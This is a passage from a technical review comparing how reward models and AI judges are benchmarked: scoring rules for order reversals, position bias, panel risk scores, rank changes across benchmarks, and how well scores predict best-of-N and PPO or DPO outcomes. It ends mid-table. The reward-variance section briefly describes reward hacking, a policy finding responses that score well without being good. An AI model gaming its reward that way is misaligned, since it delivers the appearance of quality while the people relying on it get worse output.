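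Scores on formats that vary style depend less on the kind of judge. The RM-Bench results for SOLAR and Skywork showed that hard accuracy rises or falls with a grader's bias toward plain or elaborate responses, and AI judges can have such biases too. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between response length and verdict for 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human votes; the highest value was about 0.01. This suggests that current AI judges would lose little accuracy on hard pairs, but MT-Bench doesn't deliberately pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one.

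### JudgeBench without the penalty for reversals

Tan and colleagues concluded that reward models generally outperform AI judges. The five reward models they tested scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the best of them, and models that reason at length before answering scored higher, up to 80.9% for o3-mini. Every other AI judge scored below 58%.

The two Skywork critics, AI judges fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, can be re-scored exactly because they never declared a tie or gave an invalid answer. The 8B critic was right in both orders on 187 of the 350 pairs and reversed its verdict on 66. Averaging the two orders counts each reversal as half right, which adds 33 pairs for a total of 220, or 62.9%. The same calculation raises the 70B critic's score from 57.4% to 66.6%.

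| Grader | Kind | Reversals count as wrong | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork critic, 70B | AI judge | 57.4% | 66.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Reward model | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | AI judge | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 59.4% | 59.4% |
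| GRM-Gemma-2B | Reward model | 59.4% | 59.4% |

Under the JudgeBench rule, both critics rank below all five reward models. With averaging, the 70B critic moves to first place and the 8B critic to fourth. The 70B critic then leads the best reward model by 2.3 points, well within the sampling error of about seven points for two graders with independent errors.

The 8B critic and the 8B reward model are the most comparable judges, since Skywork trained both from the same Llama model. The reward model is 31 pairs ahead under the JudgeBench rule and two pairs behind with averaging. So training the model to write verdicts rather than output scores seems to have made little difference, although the training data also differed.

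Tan and colleagues also point out that this reward model beats its base model, 62.3% to 40.9%. But Whitehouse and colleagues, using a different prompt, measured the base model's average accuracy over the two orders at 54.9%. By that measure, training improved accuracy by about seven points instead of 21.

Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-4o also moves from 14 points behind the best reward model, which scores 64.3%, to two points ahead of it. In their test of goal-reversed prompts, Song and colleagues counted a right verdict plus a tie as wrong and measured GPT-4o at 50.3% with the ordinary question. Tan and colleagues counted that combination as right and reported 56.6%. Norman and colleagues used one verdict per pair and got 66.7%.

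The prompts and possibly the model versions also differed, so the scoring rule isn't the only cause of the change in scores. Under the strict rule, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 61.7%, 11 points more than the May version. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost 17 points between its two versions. When a comparison gives only a model's general name, the difference between versions can therefore be larger than the effect of the scoring rule.

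A user may still have good reason to prefer the order-swapped score. For example, if the judge decides a contest between two systems, neither should win because its response came first. The 8B critic and the 8B reward model are right about equally often, but the critic's verdict depends on the order for almost one pair in five. The order-swapped score measures how often the critic picks the correct response in both orders.

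A user who acts only on matching verdicts may also prefer a critic. The 70B critic gives matching verdicts on 82% of pairs, and 70% of those verdicts are correct. A user can do something similar with a reward model by setting aside pairs with close scores, but the model's JudgeBench accuracy doesn't measure how well that would work.

### Judging pairs from one's own answers

A judge's rank also depends on which model wrote the responses. JudgeBench keeps only questions that this model sometimes gets wrong, so its questions reflect that model's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues tested this by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

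| Judge | 350 pairs by GPT-4o | 270 pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |

Claude leads by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 points on its own pairs. Its score falls 19.5 points between the two sets, and their different subject mixes account for only half a point of that. If GPT-4o's pairs had the same subject mix as Claude's, Claude would score 63.8% on them.

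GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its own pairs than on Claude's, although judging its own pairs should put it at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues infer that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, produces pairs that are harder to tell apart in general. If judging their own pairs lowers both models' scores equally, the reduction is about 8.4 points. After correcting for it, the two are almost equally good judges, whereas they look far apart on the original JudgeBench set.

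The selection of questions explains Claude's low score on its own pairs better than self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. A model that has learned a false fact will sometimes write it in an answer, and will probably accept it when judging. Song and colleagues attribute the low score to self-preference, but that is unlikely because Claude wrote both responses in every pair.

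The reward models in the 2024 comparison did not have this disadvantage, since none of them came from GPT-4o. The 620-pair version of JudgeBench adds Claude's pairs, which reduces the disadvantage for GPT-4o but creates one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer judges should be less affected, unless they make the same mistakes as older models.

### The same judges under different rules in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, at temperature zero. They collected a single verdict per item on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the first RewardBench. For 17 of the judges, they also repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times in both orders. Subtracting half the reversal rate from the single-verdict accuracy gives an estimate of each judge's order-swapped accuracy on JudgeBench.

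The last column of the table estimates how often a judge is correct when its verdicts match in both orders.

| Judge | One verdict | Reversal rate | Right in both orders (estimate) | Matching verdicts correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.5% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 15.6% | 79.0% | 93.6% |
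| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 12.1% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76.0% | 84.9% |
| GLM-5 | 80.4% | 22.7% | 69.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 48.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 25.3% | 53.8% | 72.0% |

The estimates assume that the judges didn't tie and that their accuracy in the single order is close to their average over both orders. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimate of 48.6% agrees well with direct measurements of 50.0% by Tan and colleagues and 48.3% by Song and colleagues.

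GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 are almost equally accurate with a single verdict. GPT-5.4 is about seven points ahead when a verdict that changes with the order of the responses counts as wrong, because its verdicts change less than half as often. But GPT-5.4 is wrong in both orders on about 14% of pairs, compared with 8% for GLM-5. GLM-5 is therefore about four points more accurate for a user who acts only on matching verdicts, although it leaves 23% of pairs undecided, more than GPT-5.4's 10.5%.

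None of the 17 judges moves more than two places in the ranking when scoring uses verdicts from both orders instead of a single verdict. The more accurate judges also tend to be more consistent, so using both orders mostly lowers the scores of judges already near the bottom. The gap between the best and worst judge grows from 32 points to about 49.

Changing the format has a larger effect on how the judges compare with reward models. The best reward model of 2024, at 64.3%, would come last in this group on single verdicts, just behind Qwen 3 8B. When the judges are scored on both orders, it would rank fourteenth of 18, ahead of Qwen 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini.

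Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge at temperature zero can repeat the same position-dependent mistake on every run. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.979 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, yet it reversed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the order changed.

### When several judges agree

Some evaluators take the majority verdict of a panel of AI judges. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) examined how far one can trust such a verdict on a single item, using five datasets and panels of 5 to 17 judges. The majority was wrong on 19.4% of items in HaluEval, which tests for invented facts, and on 37.1% in LLMBar, which tests whether responses follow instructions. Error rates on the other three datasets were between 21% and 34.3%.

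Ba and colleagues propose a risk score called SCUR, which needs no correct answers. It combines three warning signs:

- the panel's overall preference is close to even;
- a judge is unsure, or its confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict;
- preferences shift when the order of the responses or the judging instructions change.

To evaluate the risk score, they calculated the probability that a wrong verdict gets a higher score than a right one. Random scores would achieve 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler method, which uses only the uncertainty in the judges' average preference. If an evaluator accepts only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, the average error rate falls from 26.9% to 14.7% with SCUR and to 17.4% with the simpler method.

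In one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose the response that the human voter had rejected. SCUR gave this verdict a risk of 0.967 out of 1 because the panel's preference was extremely sensitive to the order of the responses. By vote count alone, the unanimous verdict would have looked as safe as possible. Changing the order can therefore reveal a doubtful verdict even when it doesn't change the vote.

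Order isn't essential to SCUR, since it also beat the simpler methods on the two datasets without swapped responses. However, the error rates are weak evidence about the strongest current judges. On LLMBar, the panel was five open models that had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. On Chatbot Arena, an "error" is a disagreement with a human voter, who may have been wrong or had different tastes.

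### Rankings across benchmarks

The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested change rank much more between benchmarks than between scoring rules on JudgeBench. Eleven of them move at least four places between their best and worst benchmark when ranked by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
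| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

The paper's text places both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, but its table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench. The text also gives Llama 3.3 70B's drop as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others, and the table supports 15.

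These changes have little to do with format, because all three tests require one verdict on a pair of answers. Most of the changes are between MT-Bench and the other two tests. The rank correlation, calculated from published results, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, where 1 means the same order, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. MT-Bench's labels are based on which chatbot answer people preferred, while JudgeBench and much of RewardBench test correctness.

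MT-Bench also separates the judges poorly. Their kappas run from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The sampling error for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench is about ±0.03, a range that includes the scores of every judge from second to fourteenth place. The true error is probably larger, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and many comparisons share a question.

Some of the movement may come from differences in reasoning settings. To keep conditions comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, including DeepSeek V3.2, which fell 10 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench. Their configuration table lists no such restriction for MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B, which rose 12 and 6 places. Reasoning should help more with a maths problem than with a question of taste. But these settings can't explain all of the movement,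 since Claude Haiku 4.5 rose 8 places without reasoning.

Most judges also reverse their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The average reversal rate rises from 9.9% to 17.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate more than triples, from 7.7% to 25.3%. According to the paper's text, the rate rose by at least half for seven of 16 judges, but its table shows this for ten of 17.

Reversal rates fell instead for Claude Opus 4.6, from 3.8% to 2.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 3.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 also improved, by smaller proportions. Norman and colleagues suggest that some current systems judge harder items more consistently. A simpler explanation is that JudgeBench isn't hard for Claude and Gemini. Every reversal there includes one wrong verdict, so a judge with an average accuracy of 96.4% can reverse itself on at most 7.2% of pairs. MT-Bench includes close comparisons with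 no clearly right answer, on which even an excellent judge may reverse itself.

### Reward models on five benchmarks

Published evidence suggests that the choice of benchmark hardly matters for reward models. Malik and colleagues scored 17 reward models on five tests and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for every pair of tests. The tests included RewardBench 2, which uses four responses per prompt, RM-Bench, which contrasts response styles, and ordinary pairwise comparisons of responses.

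But three of the 17 models are far worse than the rest, because Malik and colleagues deliberately trained them on flipped preference data. On RewardBench 2, these three scored 6.1%, 22.1% and 41.4%, while the other 14 scored between 49.8% and 72.6%. Any reasonable test would put them at the bottom, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation even if the others are only weakly correlated. The table shows the correlations without these three models.

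| Pair of tests | All 17 models | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench and PPE correctness | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RM-Bench and RewardBench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| PPE correctness and RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| PPE correctness and PPE human votes | 0.93 | 0.63 |
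| RM-Bench and PPE human votes | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| RewardBench and PPE human votes | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The three weak models therefore produce much of the apparent agreement. A developer choosing among decent reward models would learn little about human votes from the first RewardBench. But the new correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 models. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.26, and from about 0.7 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.90. Many of the models also share a base model or training data, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

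The strongest remaining correlation is between RewardBench, which mostly uses pairs, and RewardBench 2, which mostly uses four responses. Changing the number of responses therefore doesn't seem to reorder reward models much. RM-Bench also uses pairs and reuses prompts from the first RewardBench, but its correlation with RewardBench is lower, at 0.69. Its controlled styles and different responses may matter more than the number of responses.

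Training data can also raise a model's score on some tests and not others. Two of the reward models started from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. One was trained on the Tulu preference data, and the other on Skywork's collection, which its developers chose to do well on existing benchmarks.

| Test | Tulu data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0% | 67.1% |
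| RM-Bench | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| PPE correctness | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| PPE human votes | 63.5% | 61.1% |

The Skywork data gives a large advantage on both RewardBench versions, almost none on RM-Bench, and a small disadvantage on PPE. In a related finding, Malik and colleagues noticed that scores on the two RewardBench versions agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

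### Leading scores and the rules behind them

On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, each giving one verdict per pair with reasoning switched off or limited. The gap is about three pairs, and the models' order depends on how one treats pairs without a usable verdict. These results predate newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so other judges may now score higher.

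Opus has the higher kappa, probably because undecided pairs count in kappa but not in accuracy. If so, and if the labels are balanced, the published figures imply about 7 undecided pairs for Opus and 17 for Gemini. Counting those pairs as wrong would put accuracy at about 93.6% for Opus and 91.7% for Gemini.

Neither of GPT-5.4's figures is directly comparable with o3-mini's 80.9%, which Tan and colleagues measured in both orders with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 is a much newer OpenAI model, yet its single-verdict accuracy without reasoning is only 81.2%, and its estimated order-swapped accuracy, 76.0%, is lower than o3-mini's. The reasoning setting probably matters more here than the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues reported 82.1% for Skill-RM on the 620-pair version of the benchmark.

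Skill-RM scores 85.0% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the best score in the original paper, 84.1% for a Skywork reward model. Both scores are averages over six domains, including Ties. The table shows three of the leading graders from the original paper. LMUnit is a fine-tuned model that Malik and colleagues classify as an AI judge.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
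|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 90.1% | 81.1% |
| **Overall** | **84.1%** | **82.1%** | **79.5%** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of the Skywork model in maths and 18 points behind in focus, so the choice of domains affects the comparison between a reward model and a general-purpose AI judge. Without the focus domain, the Skywork model's overall lead would fall from 4.6 points to 2.0.

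Malik and colleagues report only the better result from two prompts for each AI judge, which can also decide close rankings. Claude Opus 4 is tied for ninth at 76.5%, and losing half a point would drop it to eleventh, behind a reward model at 76.1%. Publishing both results for each AI judge would show how much the choice of prompt contributed.

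## Which format predicts performance in use

Benchmark scores are much better at predicting how well a reward model picks among several responses than how well it trains a language model. In one set of 17 reward models, the three best at picking responses were among the six worst for training. Only weak evidence suggests that tests with more than two responses per item predict performance in either use better than tests with pairs. The skills a benchmark covers seem to matter more than the number of responses per item.

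### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N selection resembles best-of-N sampling because only the grader's top choice counts in both. Malik and colleagues compared the two using 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. Across the reward models, average results on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

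The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the maths domain predicted maths and code results especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills. The language model was deliberately weak, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the results were of little use for judging the reward models. The correlation may therefore be lower for developers who sample from a strong model.

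The appendix also gives best-of-N results for the 17 reward models that the team scored on five benchmarks. The correlations below come from those results, and the last column again leaves out the three weak models.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N results, 17 models | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
| PPE human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
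| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

RM-Bench and the human votes both use pairs, yet they predicted best-of-N results at least as well as RewardBench 2, which mostly uses four responses. With 14 models, the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.18 to 0.88 for RewardBench 2 and from 0.65 to 0.96 for the human votes. The results therefore give no evidence that using four responses predicts performance better than using pairs, though they don't establish that pairs are better either.

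The correlations for both RewardBench versions are low mostly because of two reward models trained only on Skywork's data. These models scored 67.1% and 65.8% on RewardBench 2 but 50.0% and 49.2% in best-of-N sampling. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.86 for RewardBench 2 and from 0.43 to 0.80 for the first RewardBench. Training on Skywork's data mainly improves focus and safety, which the seven sampling tests don't measure. It also lowers factuality, which the tests do measure.

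### Does a longer list predict better than a pair?

*RMB* compares how well its lists and pairs predict reward models' performance in best-of-N sampling. Reward models picked the best of five responses, which came either from one language model or from five similar ones. The chosen responses were then evaluated on four tests: MixEval, its harder version, Arena-Hard and the safety test AdvBench. The lists generally predicted the ranking of the reward models better than the pairs did. However, the leaderboard has only eight reward models, too few for precise rank correlations. The lists and pairs can also contain different responses, so the lists' advantage could come from the items as well as the format.

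Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, come closer to isolating the format. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model in turn served as the reference, a stand-in for true quality, while the other nine played the imperfect graders. This gave 90 combinations. For each one, the team measured how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved:

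$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average reference score of a language model's responses. The original language model is $\pi_0$, the version optimised with the imperfect grader is $\pi$, and the version optimised with the reference itself is $\pi^*$. A result of 1 means that $\pi$ scores as high as $\pi^*$, so the grader's errors did not lower the average reference score.

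The table uses rank correlations to show how well three measures predicted this result. The two optimisation methods were best-of-N sampling and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Best-of-N sampling | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best-of-five | 0.666 | 0.670 |

Going from two responses to five raised the correlation by 0.02 or 0.03, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.04 for the two-response measure. With five responses, the correlation was almost the same whether the measure was accuracy or the choice of the best response. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from having more responses rather than from the scoring rule.

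More responses per prompt also take more work to label. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. When they fixed the number of comparisons annotators had to make, extra responses per prompt still helped predict the results of best-of-N sampling, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no clear benefit for PPO.

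The quality of the responses in each pair mattered too. Pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one best predicted performance in best-of-N sampling, while pairs with an excellent chosen response and a middling rejected one best predicted performance in PPO. PPO changes the language model more aggressively, so the reward model increasingly has to separate good responses from better ones.

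### AI judges that pick the best response

JETTS tests AI judges in the role that reward models usually play in best-of-N sampling. Zhou and colleagues gave ten judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, ten responses per prompt on tests of maths, code and instruction following. One of the ten was the *greedy* response, which a language model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The other nine came from random sampling. The score is

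$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where $p$ is the average quality of the selected responses and the oracle always picks the best one available. A judge that always selected the greedy response would score 0, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Method of selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Skywork critic, 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 |
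| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 0.039 |
| Greedy response | 0 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

The chance level is −0.193 because a randomly chosen response tends to be worse than the greedy one. OffsetBias and Prometheus 2 do better than chance, but a developer would get better results by using the greedy response than by letting either judge choose. Even the strongest judges achieve less than a fifth of the possible improvement over the greedy response.

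The two Skywork critics score about four points apart on RewardBench, and also on JudgeBench when a reversed verdict counts as wrong. In JETTS, the larger critic improves on the greedy response by more than four times as much as the smaller one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference is hard to see on RewardBench because the responses in each pair come from different language models, so a judge can use style to pick the better one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is about as small on JudgeBench, where one model wrote both responses in each pair. A small advantage per pair may add up when a judge compares ten responses with one another.

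Comparing every pair of responses usually worked better than rating each response alone, but it takes more judge calls. Rating ten responses takes ten calls, while comparing them takes 90, because they form 45 pairs and each pair is judged in both orders. Rating produced many ties for first place, and the result could range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on which tied response the developer picked.

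The benefit also varied by subject. Judges helped most with instruction following, but on code their results were mostly worse than the greedy response. On the maths tests GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, which takes the final answer that most of the ten responses give.

### Reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model, called the *policy*, in many small updates guided by the reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models and tested the trained models on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1%.

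| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N sampling | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.5% | 48.0–53.8% | 59.5–60.7% |
| Same lineage, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4% | 20.8–49.8% | 38.0–56.4% |
| Same lineage, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1% | 49.2–50.0% | 57.0–58.5% |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6% | 54.7–56.4% | 54.5–56.4% |

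In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores vary by almost 19 points, but PPO results vary by only 1.2. The best result came from a reward model that scored 55.5% on the benchmark. Once a reward model is good enough, a higher score seems not to improve PPO results further in this set-up.

The reward models from a different lineage started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They have the highest benchmark scores and pick the best responses, but they are poor at training this policy. One of them scored 72.6% on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's score to only 54.5%, barely higher than the reward model with near-chance accuracy did. The two lineages are still fairly close, because Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

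Training data doesn't explain the gap. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs as two Tulu-based ones. PPO reached 56.4% with the Llama-based model, compared with 59.5% and 60.3% with the other two. Malik and colleagues also repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the gap remained. The two Skywork-trained reward models share the policy's lineage but were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, which may explain their smaller shortfall.

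Scores on other benchmarks also correlate negatively with PPO results. Among the 14 reward models with decent scores, the correlation is about −0.72 for RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE correctness, −0.81 for the first RewardBench and −0.29 for PPE human votes. The five mismatched reward models account for most of the negative correlation, since they tend to have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. Better accuracy doesn't make training worse, but a developer who picked the top model on any of these benchmarks could easily end up with a mismatched one.

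Liu and colleagues reported a more favourable result for RM-Bench. They compared four reward models, trained on different preference datasets, with the policies trained against each using PPO. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance in maths, code and safety was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. They used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers to coding questions tend to share one style.

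Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, the number that four reward models and three subjects would give. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 would run from just below zero to about 0.85, so the difference between the two benchmarks could be due to chance.

Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic test of human preferences. They used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response each reward model ranked highest became the chosen one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models and three unmodified ones.

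Pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the outcome, with a correlation of 0.77. On the correctness tests, pairwise accuracy was also a better predictor than the measures that summarise best-of-K curves. Frick and colleagues caution that those measures may be more useful for training methods more prone to over-optimisation than DPO. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

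With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. This correlation is also the highest among many combinations of measure and subject, so a new experiment would probably find a lower one. Higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. InternLM2-20B averaged 63% on the correctness tests and InternLM2-7B averaged 60%, but the policy trained with the 20B model had an Arena score of 1173, compared with 1204 for the policy trained with the 7B model. Before training, the policy scored 1178.

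A reward model's weakest subject may matter more than its average accuracy. When Frick and colleagues summarised a reward model's accuracy by its lower category scores, the correlation rose to 0.80. Training can exploit a weakness in any subject, including one that an average can hide.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this with the *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ from the policy $\pi$, it is

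$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, training receives almost no signal about which to prefer. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

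An experiment tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a simpler algorithm related to PPO. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the rewards treated as true. One reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

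After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed grader, and the experiment compared only a handful of graders. With longer training, the benefit of an inaccurate grader can also disappear through *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

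None of the usual formats would show that the scores are squeezed together. Pairwise accuracy, order-swapped accuracy and best-of-N selection stay the same under any change that preserves the ranking. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 compares distances between scores, but its result would not change if all the distances shrank by the same factor. Developers can measure the variance without labels by putting the reward models on a common scale and scoring a sample of the policy's responses.

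Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model can separate one language model's responses clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. This might explain why the Llama-based reward models failed to train Tulu, although the 17 runs didn't test that explanation.

Wen and colleagues separately object that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different results. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. As best-of-N sampling chose from more responses, some reward models kept improving the reference score, while others of similar accuracy eventually lowered it.

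The two papers disagree about whether a test should use the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly for training the policy if they were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own responses. The results may differ because of the reward models used. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so one that was accurate on one set of responses would probably be accurate on another. Razin and colleagues instead varied where the training responses came from.

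Malik and colleagues reply that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Their PPO runs support this. A reward model that had learned to prefer wrong responses lowered the policy's score from 54.1% to 38.0%, and another, which scored 41.4% on RewardBench 2, produced a smaller gain than the decent reward models of the same lineage. Razin and colleagues found that training with a public reward model that had high variance but low accuracy raised that model's own scores the most, without a matching gain in true quality.

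High accuracy is not strictly necessary. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still train a policy quickly if it scores one very good response much higher than all the others. Such a reward model is unlikely to arise by accident, so a low benchmark score remains a good reason to reject one. The objection about variance doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, because only the ranking matters there and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

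### Ranking language models

Leaderboards often use AI judges to compare language models in pairs and rank them by wins. Pairwise tests resemble this use, but a judge's accuracy on single pairs is only a rough guide to how well it ranks the models. Frick and colleagues measured both accuracy and ranking quality using 16,038 human votes on 20 language models.

| Judge and prompt | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation for 20 models |
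|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002), Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001), Arena-Hard prompt | 62.6% | 0.94 |

The older Gemini version agrees with individual votes less often than Starling but ranks the models much better. With about 84 votes for each pair of models, random mistakes largely cancel out, but more votes don't remove a bias for or against a particular model's style. Changing the prompt lowered Claude's agreement with individual votes by only two points, but its rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.85.

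Position bias would also largely cancel out if each model's responses came first equally often and the bias affected all models alike. But Anand found that the effect of order varies between systems, which is a reason to run both orders.

How well a reward model ranks models is a poor predictor of how well it trains them. In the DPO experiment, a reward model's rank correlation on these 20 models had almost no relationship with the Arena score of the policy it trained.

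### Choosing a format for each use

| Use | Closest format | Chance level | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
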